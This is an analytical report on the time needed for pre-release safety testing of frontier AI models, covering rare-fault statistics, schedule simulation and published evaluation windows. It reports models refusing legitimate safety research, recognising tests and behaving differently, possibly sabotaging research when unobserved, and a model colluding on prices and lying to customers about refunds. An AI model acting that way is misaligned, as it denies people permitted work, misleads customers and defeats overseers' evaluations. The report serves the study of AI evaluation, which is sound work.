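That could easily cost more than a million dollars. The work would take about 21 person-months, so ten specialists would need roughly nine weeks once the tasks were written. More staff would shorten this a lot because the attempts don't depend on each other. If the company could find a hundred specialists, they could finish in a week.

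Other tests need materials that are hard to buy. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that clients had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find serious software flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, the company would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for details of such flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $1 million to $2 million for twenty.

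Researchers are looking for alternatives to timing people on tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum discussion, mentions having AI judges estimate how long a task would take a person. If that works, computing power could replace some of the specialists who are timed now.

Revising a test also adds work, because scores from the old and new versions aren't directly comparable. Under METR's revised suite, the estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. A team that wants to compare a new model with its predecessors has to rerun all the older models on the new version, which isn't always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

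### The pace of human studies

Testers sometimes need to know whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and they can't learn that from a benchmark. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both groups worked on laboratory tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence.

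The laboratory work took eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, about 34 weeks after the first session. Those 34 weeks don't include the time spent designing the trial, piloting it and recruiting participants. A company could get the results to its decision-makers well before publication. More participants would have made the results more certain, but hiring people wouldn't have shortened the laboratory work much, because each participant had to keep cells alive through three successive rounds of growth, and pass that task, before attempting to produce a virus.

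The models also changed during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end, so the results come from a mixture of models.

Eight weeks was also too short for a clear answer. Four of the 77 people with access to the models completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19% in the two groups. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Under a standard sample-size formula, a 90% chance would have required roughly 440 people in each group.

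The result is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help. Participants with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and they did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Measuring steps as well as final success gives more information from the same eight weeks, and future trials should probably do it from the start. The researchers suggest that such trials may also need larger pilot studies or more time, either of which would lengthen the schedule.

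A laboratory with six weeks between finishing a model and launching it can't fit in a trial like this. It can run one on an earlier model and use the result to draw conclusions about the new one. A large effect would be a strong warning, but a null result would be weak evidence about a more capable successor.

### The smallest number of runs

When testers are looking for a rare fault, statistics set a minimum amount of testing. By the 3 ÷ p rule, n clean runs show with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.) The 30,000 runs needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 are manageable for short conversations, but long tasks are another matter. If each run is an eight-hour task and the testers can do 200 at once:

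30,000 × 8 ÷ 200 = 1,200 hours, or 50 days

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | 200 at once | 2,000 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 days | under a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50 days | 5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 500 days | 50 days |

More computing power shortens this part almost in proportion, until every run happens at once and the test takes eight hours. METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes Hawk, its free software for running evaluations in the cloud at a very large scale. But Axios reports that external evaluators often can't use such capacity because they share a single access point with a cap on use. If four teams split the 200 runs equally, each would need 200 days.

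Butler and Finelli applied the argument to systems such as flight controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Such a system might be allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still take an average of 114 years.

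In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to compare the safety of driverless cars with that of human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car was no worse, a developer would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Driverless cars would also have some fatal crashes, so this is a minimum. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

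Fifty days looks short by comparison only because 1 in 10,000 is a lenient standard. If customers started a million such tasks a day, a fault that rare would still occur about 100 times daily.

### What the 50 days assume

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and most of them make the 50 days look better than they are.

- The runs are independent samples of real use. If testers repeat 100 scenarios 300 times each, they learn a lot about those scenarios and little about any others.
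- Nobody retrains the model partway through.
- No failure occurs. After one failure, testers who leave the model alone need about 47,400 runs in total to reach the same bound, or 79 days.
- The grader catches every failure. If it misses a fifth of them, testers need 37,500 runs, or about 63 days.

Grading can take longer than running the tests. Butler and Finelli noted that someone also has to determine whether each answer is correct. At ten minutes each, grading 30,000 transcripts by hand would take 5,000 hours, or about 33 person-months. In practice another model has to do most of the grading, so the team also needs time to check how many failures that model misses.

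A lower confidence level shortens the test. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. At that level, the 50-day test would take about 12 days. A schedule that includes testing to "rule out" a fault should therefore state the confidence level.

Butler and Finelli also rejected the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, which matters for AI safeguards. Suppose a developer has two filters, and 3,000 trials of each without a miss show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. If the filters fail independently, fewer than one harmful request in a million should get past both. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. To support the one-in-a-million claim without assuming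 independence, testers would have to try about 3 million harmful requests on the two filters together, with none getting past both.

Choosing better tests saves more time than any of this. Suppose that all of a model's failures occur in 1% of situations, such as when someone tells it that it is about to be shut down. An overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is then 1 in 100 within those situations, and testers can rule it out with 300 runs instead of 30,000. With 200 runs at a time, that takes less than a day. But testers have to know which situations cause the failures. Red-teamers can look for them, but they can't show that they have found them all.

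### Models that recognise a test

Clean runs are much weaker evidence if a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only the other 3,000 of the 30,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on the fault rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Restoring the original bound would take 300,000 runs and 500 days. Testers don't know the true percentage, so they can't simply correct for it.

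METR saw Sol reason about its test environment. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam says models are so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control, is less pessimistic. He told NPR that it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside test settings, but he sees fairly strong evidence that current systems aren't gaming their tasks to pursue a very long-term goal.

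More time helps with this problem only if testers spend it on something other than extra runs, such as more realistic tests or records of how the model behaves inside the company. METR argues that a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's broader risk assessment exercises took much longer than a few weeks. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates one to February and March 2026 and another to August through October. Work on that scale would have to start long before a model was ready to launch.

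### A budget for one model

The table adds up the weeks needed for two hypothetical rounds of testing, assuming each job starts after the previous one ends. In the first round, the existing tests still work and the developer wants to rule out a fault rate of 1 in 1,000. In the second, the developer needs new tests and wants to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Job | Old tests | New tests | What shortens it |
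|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up and elicitation | 2 | 4 | Ready-made software, deeper access |
| Building tests | 0 | 9 | More specialists |
| Running tests | 1 | 7 | More computing power |
| Red-teaming | 2 | 3 | More attackers |
| Analysis | 1 | 2 | Automated grading, more staff |
| Fixes and retesting | 6 | 6 | Repairs that work first time |
| Total | 12 | 31 | |

The nine weeks allow for ten specialists to time 50 long tasks, and the seven weeks cover the 50 days of running time. The six weeks for repairs come from the earlier estimate of when repairs have a 70% chance of having succeeded, if each round has a one in three chance of success. The figures for red-teaming and analysis are guesses, and a developer should replace them with figures from its own records.

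Neither total includes a human study, which would add at least eight weeks if it followed the other work. Both totals are also based on the developer running the full number of tests only once, on the final version. If the 30,000 runs reveal a fault that requires retraining, repeating them would add seven weeks to the longer plan, on top of the time needed for the repair.

Doubling the computing power would take three and a half weeks off the longer plan, and doubling the number of specialists would take off another four and a half, leaving 23 weeks. Repairs would then take longer than any other step. Neither change would shorten them, because each round of repairs can't start until the results of the previous one are in.

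## Testing a plan by its dependencies and by simulation

The 12-week and 31-week budgets add up the jobs' durations as if each job started when the last one ended. Most developers would run some jobs at the same time, so the finish date depends on which jobs have to wait for others. Schedulers calculate that date with the critical path method, then use simulation to estimate how likely the project is to meet it.

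### The critical path and float

The method needs a list of tasks, how long each task takes, and which other tasks must finish before it can start. Suppose set-up takes 5 days. Capability tests and red-teaming then run in parallel, with the tests taking 24 days and red-teaming taking 18. The launch decision needs both sets of results and takes another 5 days.

Set-up ends on day 5, red-teaming on day 23 and the capability tests on day 29. The decision can't begin until both red-teaming and the capability tests are done, so the plan finishes on day 34.

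Working backward from day 34, the decision has to start at the end of day 29. Red-teaming could therefore start as late as the end of day 11 instead of day 5, which gives it 6 days of float. The capability tests have no float. The critical path runs through set-up, the capability tests and the decision:

5 + 24 + 5 = 34 days

The critical path can change during a project. If red-teaming takes 26 days instead of 18, it becomes critical and the project finishes on day 36. Tasks on the same path also share their float. If the red-teamers start 4 days late, whoever writes up their findings has only 2 days to spare.

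### How an impossible plan can look feasible

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) describes several faults that make a calculated finish date meaningless.

The simplest flaw is a missing link between tasks. If nobody links red-teaming to the launch decision, red-teaming can run months late without moving the launch on the chart. A missing link often shows up as a huge amount of float, the time a task can slip without delaying the end date. GAO found seven unfinished tasks with more than 1,300 working days of float, or about five years, in the schedule for an air traffic system that the Federal Aviation Administration was developing in six-month cycles.

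Fixed dates cause a similar problem. Suppose an executive wants to launch on day 30, so the scheduler fixes the start of the decision at the end of day 25. The chart now shows a launch on day 30, but the decision starts four days before the capability tests end on day 29. The only warning is that set-up and the tests have a float of minus 4 days. Removing the fixed date returns the launch to day 34.

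A lag is a gap between two tasks, with no work or people assigned to it. Schedulers sometimes use a lag to push a task to a convenient date, or to represent a wait such as a document review. GAO recommends representing such a wait as a task instead, so that somebody can monitor it. An external evaluator's review of a model should have its own line in the plan for the same reason.

Tasks can also look parallel when they aren't. If the capability tests and red-teaming each need the same engineer full time for 15 days, the engineer needs 30 days, but the plan allows 24.

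The most serious omission from a release plan is usually time for rework. GAO notes that schedules often assume tests will succeed, though experience shows that some fail. A plan with no time for repairs and retesting can meet its release date only if the safety tests find nothing serious.

### The standard checks

GAO's guide sets out ten practices for a sound schedule. The schedule includes all the work, puts it in order, assigns people and equipment to it and gives each task a realistic duration. The dates in the detailed plan match the ones managers see. The critical path is continuous, the float is believable, and someone has simulated the risks. The team updates the schedule with actual progress and keeps the original plan for comparison.

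GAO doesn't set passing scores, because a single bad link between tasks can make the whole calculation wrong. One of its tests, particularly useful to an outside reviewer, is to add 500 or 1,000 days to a task and see whether the finish date moves. If the team adds 500 days to red-teaming and the launch date doesn't move, the launch doesn't depend on red-teaming.

The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which oversees contractors for the US Department of Defense, uses numbers. Its *Earned Value Management System (EVMS) Program Analysis Pamphlet (PAP)* (2012) sets out a 14-point assessment. The pamphlet refers to a separate section for the last two points, and Soma, a commercial guide, gives a threshold of 0.95 for them.

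| Check | What the reviewer measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Unfinished tasks with no predecessor or no successor | At most 5% |
| Leads | Links that let a task start before its predecessor ends | None |
| Lags | Links with a built-in delay | At most 5% |
| Relationship types | Links in which one task finishes before the next starts | At least 90% |
| Hard constraints | Tasks held to a fixed date | At most 5% |
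| High float | Tasks with more than 44 working days of float | At most 5% |
| Negative float | Tasks already too late for a required date | Ideally none |
| High duration | Tasks planned to take more than 44 working days | At most 5% |
| Invalid dates | Forecasts in the past, or "actual" dates in the future | None |
| Resources | Tasks with no money or hours assigned | No number given |
| Missed tasks | Tasks finishing later than originally planned | At most 5% |
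| Critical path test | Whether a deliberate delay moves the finish date equally | It should |
| Critical path length index | Whether the critical path has enough float to absorb delays | At least 0.95 |
| Baseline execution index | Tasks completed, divided by tasks due to be complete | At least 0.95 |

According to GAO's *DOD Defense Contract Management Agency*, these thresholds are a starting point for analysis and don't determine whether a contractor has complied. DCMA also doesn't check whether anyone has simulated the schedule unless the contract requires it.

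The thresholds don't suit a short release plan. In a 34-day plan, no task can have a duration or float of more than 44 days, so two of the checks always pass. If the plan has 20 tasks, one task with a missing link is exactly 5%, which also passes, even if the missing link is between red-teaming and the launch. When a plan has so few tasks, a reviewer should look at every link instead of calculating percentages.

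### Evidence that the checks predict delay

The US Department of Energy's *Schedule Health Metrics* (2014), a set of training slides, describes health checks as a way to tell whether a schedule is "predictive", but there is little evidence that they do this.

The most direct test is in a master's dissertation, *An investigation into the relationship between schedule quality and project success*. Stott (2021) ran the 14-point assessment on 198 schedules from UK construction projects and compared the results with whether each project met its contractual completion date. He found no statistically significant linear relationship between the results and delay. A linear test could miss a threshold, such as delays becoming common only when a schedule is very badly built, but it would probably have detected a strong, simple link in 198 projects.

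Survey evidence is more favourable. *Metrics That Matter* analysed 44 surveys and found that projects using more diagnostic metrics had better schedule performance. Well-run organisations may use more metrics, so the metrics may not have caused the better performance.

Some studies show how common the faults are but not what they lead to. Jamal, Abdelaty and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of construction baseline schedule quality in transportation projects*, examined the schedules of four American road projects and found that they met between 14% and 71% of GAO's practices. Four projects are too few to tell whether the worse schedules led to longer delays.

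The checks on a plan's links are still worth running, because a plan that fails them badly has a finish date that was entered by hand rather than calculated from the work. Passing them shows only that the software can add up the durations correctly, so a plan that allows two days for a three-week job can still pass.

### Why parallel tasks make delay likelier

Even a well-built plan tends to finish later than its chart shows. When several tasks have to finish before the next can start, the slowest one sets the date. GAO calls the added risk "merge bias". If two independent tasks each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is:

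0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

If a milestone depends on three independent tasks, each with a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all three do is about 22%. Each manager can truthfully report that their own task will probably be on time, even though the milestone will probably be late.

The chance of meeting a milestone falls quickly as more tasks feed into it. GAO reviewed the schedule for a Coast Guard ship in which 57 tasks led directly into one delivery milestone. The programme had identified only one risk and had not run a simulation. If all 57 tasks could delay the milestone, and each independently had a 99% chance of being on time, the milestone would have a 56% chance of being on time. In practice, some of the tasks probably had enough spare time to run late without delaying the milestone.

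### Simulating a schedule

Hand calculation becomes impractical when a plan has dozens of uncertain tasks, so schedulers use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values repeatedly.

1. The scheduler gives each task a range of durations, typically the shortest, most likely and longest.
2. The computer picks a duration for every task at random from its range and recalculates the critical path and the finish date.
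3. It does this thousands of times and counts how many of the runs finish by each date.

In GAO's example of building a house, adding up the planned durations gives a finish date of 10 February. About 7% of the simulated projects finish by then, 50% finish by 25 February, and 70% finish by 2 March.

GAO also describes a forecast whose outcome is known. In 2009 it simulated the construction of a veterans' medical centre in Las Vegas, using 20 risks drawn partly from interviews with 14 experts. The building had to be finished by 29 August 2011. The simulation gave a less than 1% chance of finishing by 20 October 2011, a 50% chance by 1 March 2012 and an 80% chance by 17 May 2012. The Department of Veterans Affairs accepted the building on 14 December 2011.

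The simulation correctly showed that the deadline was unrealistic, but its median forecast was a six-month delay and the actual delay was three and a half months. GAO says such results show what will happen if the team does nothing more about its risks, so good management may explain part of the difference. One building project is too little evidence to judge how accurate simulations are.

### NASA's 70% rule

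NASA has made simulation part of its approval process. The agency's inspector general attributes the policy to long-standing problems with cost and schedule estimates. NASA began adding probabilistic methods in 2006 and adopted the current requirement in 2009.

NASA (2012) defines the joint confidence level as the probability that a project will meet both its cost target and its finish date. A 70% joint level is stricter than a 70% chance of finishing on time, because a project that finishes on time but over budget counts as a failure. Under NASA's *NID 7120.122*, mission directorates plan and budget for a 70% joint level unless the decision-maker approves another. They must record their reasons for going below 70%. Prince (2019) adds in *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy* that NASA's minimum funding level is normally 50%.

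Prince, who managed a cost-estimating office at NASA, tested whether the policy had improved projects' estimates. The main development phase took on average 29.1% longer than planned for 13 missions with the analysis and 27.7% longer for 25 without it. The difference was far from statistically significant.

Prince measured delay from the project's own estimate at an early design review. NASA's official commitment comes later and includes extra margin based on the simulation, so his result doesn't show that 70% dates are unreliable. His cost figures suggest that the margin helped. For one group of 13 missions, costs grew by an average of 20.4% from the early estimates but only 4.5% from the official commitments, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same costs. The rule doesn't seem to have made project teams' first estimates less optimistic, but it may have stopped NASA from promising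 those estimates to Congress.

### A release plan worked through

The following plan is invented, but it has the same shape as many rounds of safety testing.

- Set-up takes 5 days.
- Three test tracks then run in parallel. Each has a 0.85 probability of finishing within 24 days, and otherwise takes 34. The tracks are independent.
- The launch decision takes 5 days.
- There is a 0.4 probability that testing finds a serious fault, which adds one 20-day round of retraining and retesting.

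For simplicity, we assume a track that finishes "within 24 days" takes exactly 24. If everything goes well, the plan takes 5 + 24 + 5 = 34 days, so the chart shows it ending on day 34.

All three tracks have to be on time for the decision to start on day 29. The probability of that is:

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.614

The probability that at least one track is late is 1 − 0.614 = 0.386. The delay is 10 days whether one, two or three tracks are late, because they run in parallel.

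The serious fault happens or doesn't independently of the tracks, which leaves four possible outcomes.

| Test tracks | Serious fault | Finish | Probability | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on time | No | Day 34 | 0.614 × 0.6 = 0.368 | 37% |
| At least one late | No | Day 44 | 0.386 × 0.6 = 0.232 | 60% |
| All on time | Yes | Day 54 | 0.614 × 0.4 = 0.246 | 85% |
| At least one late | Yes | Day 64 | 0.386 × 0.4 = 0.154 | 100% |

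The team has a 37% chance of meeting a 34-day deadline, so the date is feasible but a poor one to promise. There is a 63% chance that the company will reach day 34 with required work unfinished and have to either delay the launch or cut the work short.

The median finish is day 44. If that is taken as the nominal duration, the compression ratio is 34 ÷ 44, or about 0.77. NASA's 70% level, applied to schedule alone, would mean planning for day 54, and its 50% minimum would mean planning for day 44.

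The 0.4 is the least certain number in the plan, so it makes sense to vary it.

| Chance of a serious fault | By day 34 | By day 44 | By day 54 | By day 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 49% | 80% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 40% | 77% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 20% | 69% | 100% |

Day 34 falls short of the 70% standard even if a serious fault is impossible, because the three tracks alone reduce the chance of meeting that date to 61%. The chance is at least even only if the probability of a fault is below about 19%. A reviewer can therefore reject the 34-day promise without agreeing on how likely a fault is. Choosing a replacement date is harder because it depends on that probability. Day 44 meets the standard if the probability is 30% or less, and day 54 meets it up to about 78%.

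GAO suggests ranking risks by removing one at a time and recalculating. If the test tracks could never be late, the plan would still have only a 60% chance of finishing by day 34, and the day by which it has a 70% chance of finishing would still be day 54. If there could be no serious fault, that day would move to day 44. The team would therefore gain more from looking for faults in an earlier checkpoint, before day 1, than from speeding up the test tracks.

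### Where the method fails

If the team forgot to list one day of work during set-up, the best case becomes day 35 and the chance of finishing by day 34 drops from 37% to zero. The drop would be less abrupt in a real plan, where durations vary more smoothly. GAO had to add a missing task to its simulation of the Las Vegas medical centre, because the construction schedule didn't include commissioning the building's systems as a whole.

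The release plan is also incomplete because it allows for only one round of repairs. If half of all repairs fail and need another 20-day round, the chance of finishing by day 64 falls from 100% to 80%, and there is a 10% chance that the work is still unfinished after day 84.

GAO warns that when one cause lengthens several tasks in a row, very early and very late finishes both become more likely, while the average hardly changes. Suppose a hard-to-test model causes both late tracks and serious faults. The overall chance of a fault is still 40%, but it is 70% when a track is late and about 21% when none is. This link raises the chance of finishing by day 34 from 37% to 48%, and the chance of needing all 64 days from 15% to 27%.

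Links between parallel tasks have a different effect. If the three tracks share a computing cluster, so that when one is late all are, the chance that all are on time is 85% instead of 61.4%, and the chance of finishing by day 34 rises to 51%. A planner who assumes that delays are independent can therefore be too pessimistic about one date and too optimistic about another.

The largest weakness of simulation is that people can make up the inputs. GAO simulated its house-building schedule once with a range for each task and once with a list of specific risks, such as an incomplete design. The date with a 70% chance of being met was 2 March in the first simulation and 14 April in the second. Both used the same house and the same software logic, so the six-week difference comes from how people described the uncertainty.

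Staff may also give optimistic ranges because they fear being labelled troublemakers. GAO recommends interviewing them anonymously, without a manager in the room. Planners can check the staff's ranges against recorded test durations, and the final date against the uplift from past projects.

A laboratory that found serious faults in 4 of its last 10 rounds would have a basis for the 0.4, but the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.74. Across that range, the chance of finishing by day 34 falls from 54% to 16% as the probability of a serious fault rises.

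## How much time evaluators of frontier models have been given

Each track of tests in the invented release plan takes at least 24 days. External evaluators of real frontier models have usually had less than that for all their work. Most figures that developers and evaluators have published since September 2024 fall between three working days and three weeks.

### Access and usable time

A testing window runs from an evaluator's first access to a model until the release or decision that the results should inform. Evaluators can rarely spend the whole window testing the version that matters.

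METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, includes a log of an evaluation that METR describes as taking place over two weeks:

- On 4 November, METR received an early checkpoint.
- On 5 November, it gained access to the model's written reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model and the company.
- On 7 November, it received a second checkpoint.
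- On 10 November, OpenAI answered the most important questions.
- On 11 November, METR learned that the second checkpoint was the final one.
- On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally run its evaluations again.
- On 14 November, it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

After the warning about the bug, METR collected all the results it published, except those that clearly concern the early checkpoint. If the preliminary report already contained the main results, METR had gathered them in about two days. The earlier days still helped. For instance, METR found seven broken tasks by reading through the early checkpoint's failed runs.

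METR also saved time by assuming for its assessment that some of OpenAI's statements were true, rather than verifying them. One was that OpenAI had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Checking these statements would have required deeper access to the company and presumably more than two weeks.

A developer's own testing often lasts longer than any outside evaluator's access, so the length of that access doesn't indicate how long the developer tested the model. Delaney and colleagues gave this caution about GPT-5.

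### The published windows

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected most of the published figures, with quotations from the original documents. The author did the research with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to check the originals. The entries for GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max match what METR and OpenAI published, as does the UK AI Security Institute's window for Opus 4.6. That is some reason to trust the other entries, but figures that rest on the compilation alone are less certain.

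In the table, UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a group that tests models for biological risks.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Published window | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Not stated; recruiting began about seven months before launch | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About ten weeks before launch, and several more after it | miclchen |
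| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days (12 for the smaller o1-mini) | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work done in one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | One week, with an earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before launch | miclchen |
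| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |

Only GPT-4o's red-teamers, and possibly GPT-4's, had as long as the EU Code of Practice's 20 working days.

Even simple figures for evaluation time need careful reading. OpenAI says METR worked on o3 for 15 days, while miclchen quotes METR as saying it took "only three weeks". Three weeks contain 15 working days, so both may describe the same period. METR's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is dated 4 April 2025, more than a month after the model's release, so some of METR's week of work may have come too late to inform the launch.

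A week of access can also include very little testing of a particular kind. According to miclchen, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had a one-week window for Opus 4.5, which included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming." Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The model gave the company its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests for catastrophic risks. A July 2024 Washington Post article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, cites three people who said that some safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a party to celebrate the model. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints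 from employees.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed that testing had a single week and called the timing "squeezed", but said it was enough to complete the tests. He said the team had begun dry runs a few weeks before launch so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived, and had booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Much of the set-up therefore didn't use up testing time.

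In April the team had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback was sensible because a bad result would have changed which model was released without moving the launch date. But it only protected against problems that the tests could find in a week, and the team had warned the advisers who review the results that their time would be limited.

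OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said it had committed to allowing more time in future. Employees had expected the model to pass, but they complained that the company had set the launch date before anyone knew the result. The launch party lends some support to their complaint.

The dispute also shows that the length of testing depends on which testing people count. According to OpenAI's system card, as miclchen quotes it, outside red-teamers had access to various versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June. A critic's claim that OpenAI spent one week testing the model for catastrophic risks and the company's claim that outsiders had been attacking it for more than two months can both be true.

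### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025, the month OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) described the cut as being from months to days. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and the short deadlines applied to both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The word "reckless" in its title came from someone then testing models for OpenAI.

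The sources also complained about which models OpenAI tested. The company had promised to test for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by training a version of the model to be as good as possible at the dangerous task. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave only one such result, for GPT-4o. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints that it then developed further.

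OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also pointed out that no standard requires the special training. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation plausibly explains part of the change, since computers can run and grade many tests much faster than people can. It helps much less with designing a new test or preparing a special version of a model. To show whether a checkpoint is "nearly identical" to the released model, OpenAI could rerun a sample of the tests on both and publish the differences.

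OpenAI's system card for o3 addresses part of the criticism about checkpoints. Outside assessors received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates, although OpenAI describes METR's 15 days of work as an evaluation of earlier checkpoints.

The comparison between six months and a few days is less reliable. GPT-4's six months seem to cover the whole period of testing, while the "days" are what individual testers received in 2025. METR also had 15 days with o3, which is longer than the headlines suggest. METR still considered this a relatively short time, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*. It had tried only simple software for running the model as an agent and expected more effort to produce higher scores. The Financial Times report is therefore good evidence that several people close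 to the testing thought they had too little time, but weaker evidence of how much testing time had fallen.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Two outside organisations tried to test its alignment before the release, and Anthropic published their very different results in the system card.

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model over three working days. It focused on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company, and found no instance of sabotage. It also found that the model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for two earlier Claude models.

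The institute drew only cautious conclusions from its three days with the model. It warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident of not getting caught. It had tried a limited number of scenarios and had not tested routes to harm other than research sabotage. The model was also better than its predecessors at recognising tests. When shown two conversations, it picked out the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5.

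Even so, the institute got a usable answer to a narrow question. It had results from earlier models for comparison, Anthropic's own analysis largely agreed, and the institute later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. One of its earlier findings had already led to a change. The institute had told Anthropic that previous models refused legitimate safety research, and the refusal rate on Anthropic's own test of this fell from around 60% to 14% in Opus 4.6. An evaluator that returns for each release can build on its earlier work, even when each testing window is short.

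Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. It decided not to give a formal assessment. In a summary that Apollo co-wrote, Anthropic told readers not to treat the tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

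Apollo got its first checkpoint on Saturday the 24th, 12 days before the launch. That left at most eight full working days, and miclchen adds that Apollo has indicated it had less than 12 days.

The two evaluators reported different levels of test awareness. The UK institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11% for the earlier models, while Apollo observed high levels of such remarks. Both findings could easily be right, since the evaluators used different scenarios and may have had different checkpoints. Finding out which scenarios lead the model to mention being evaluated would take further work of a kind Apollo had no time for.

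In its summary, Apollo doesn't mention a request for more time or a refusal by Anthropic. Anthropic's schedule was infeasible only if Apollo's formal assessment was required.

Another outside group, Andon Labs, came across troubling behaviour while measuring how well Opus 4.6 could run a simulated vending-machine business. The model colluded on prices and lied to customers about refunds. This is less surprising given that its instructions told it to do whatever it took to maximise profit. Still, the finding suggests that testing a model in an unfamiliar setting can be as useful as spending another few days testing it in a familiar one.

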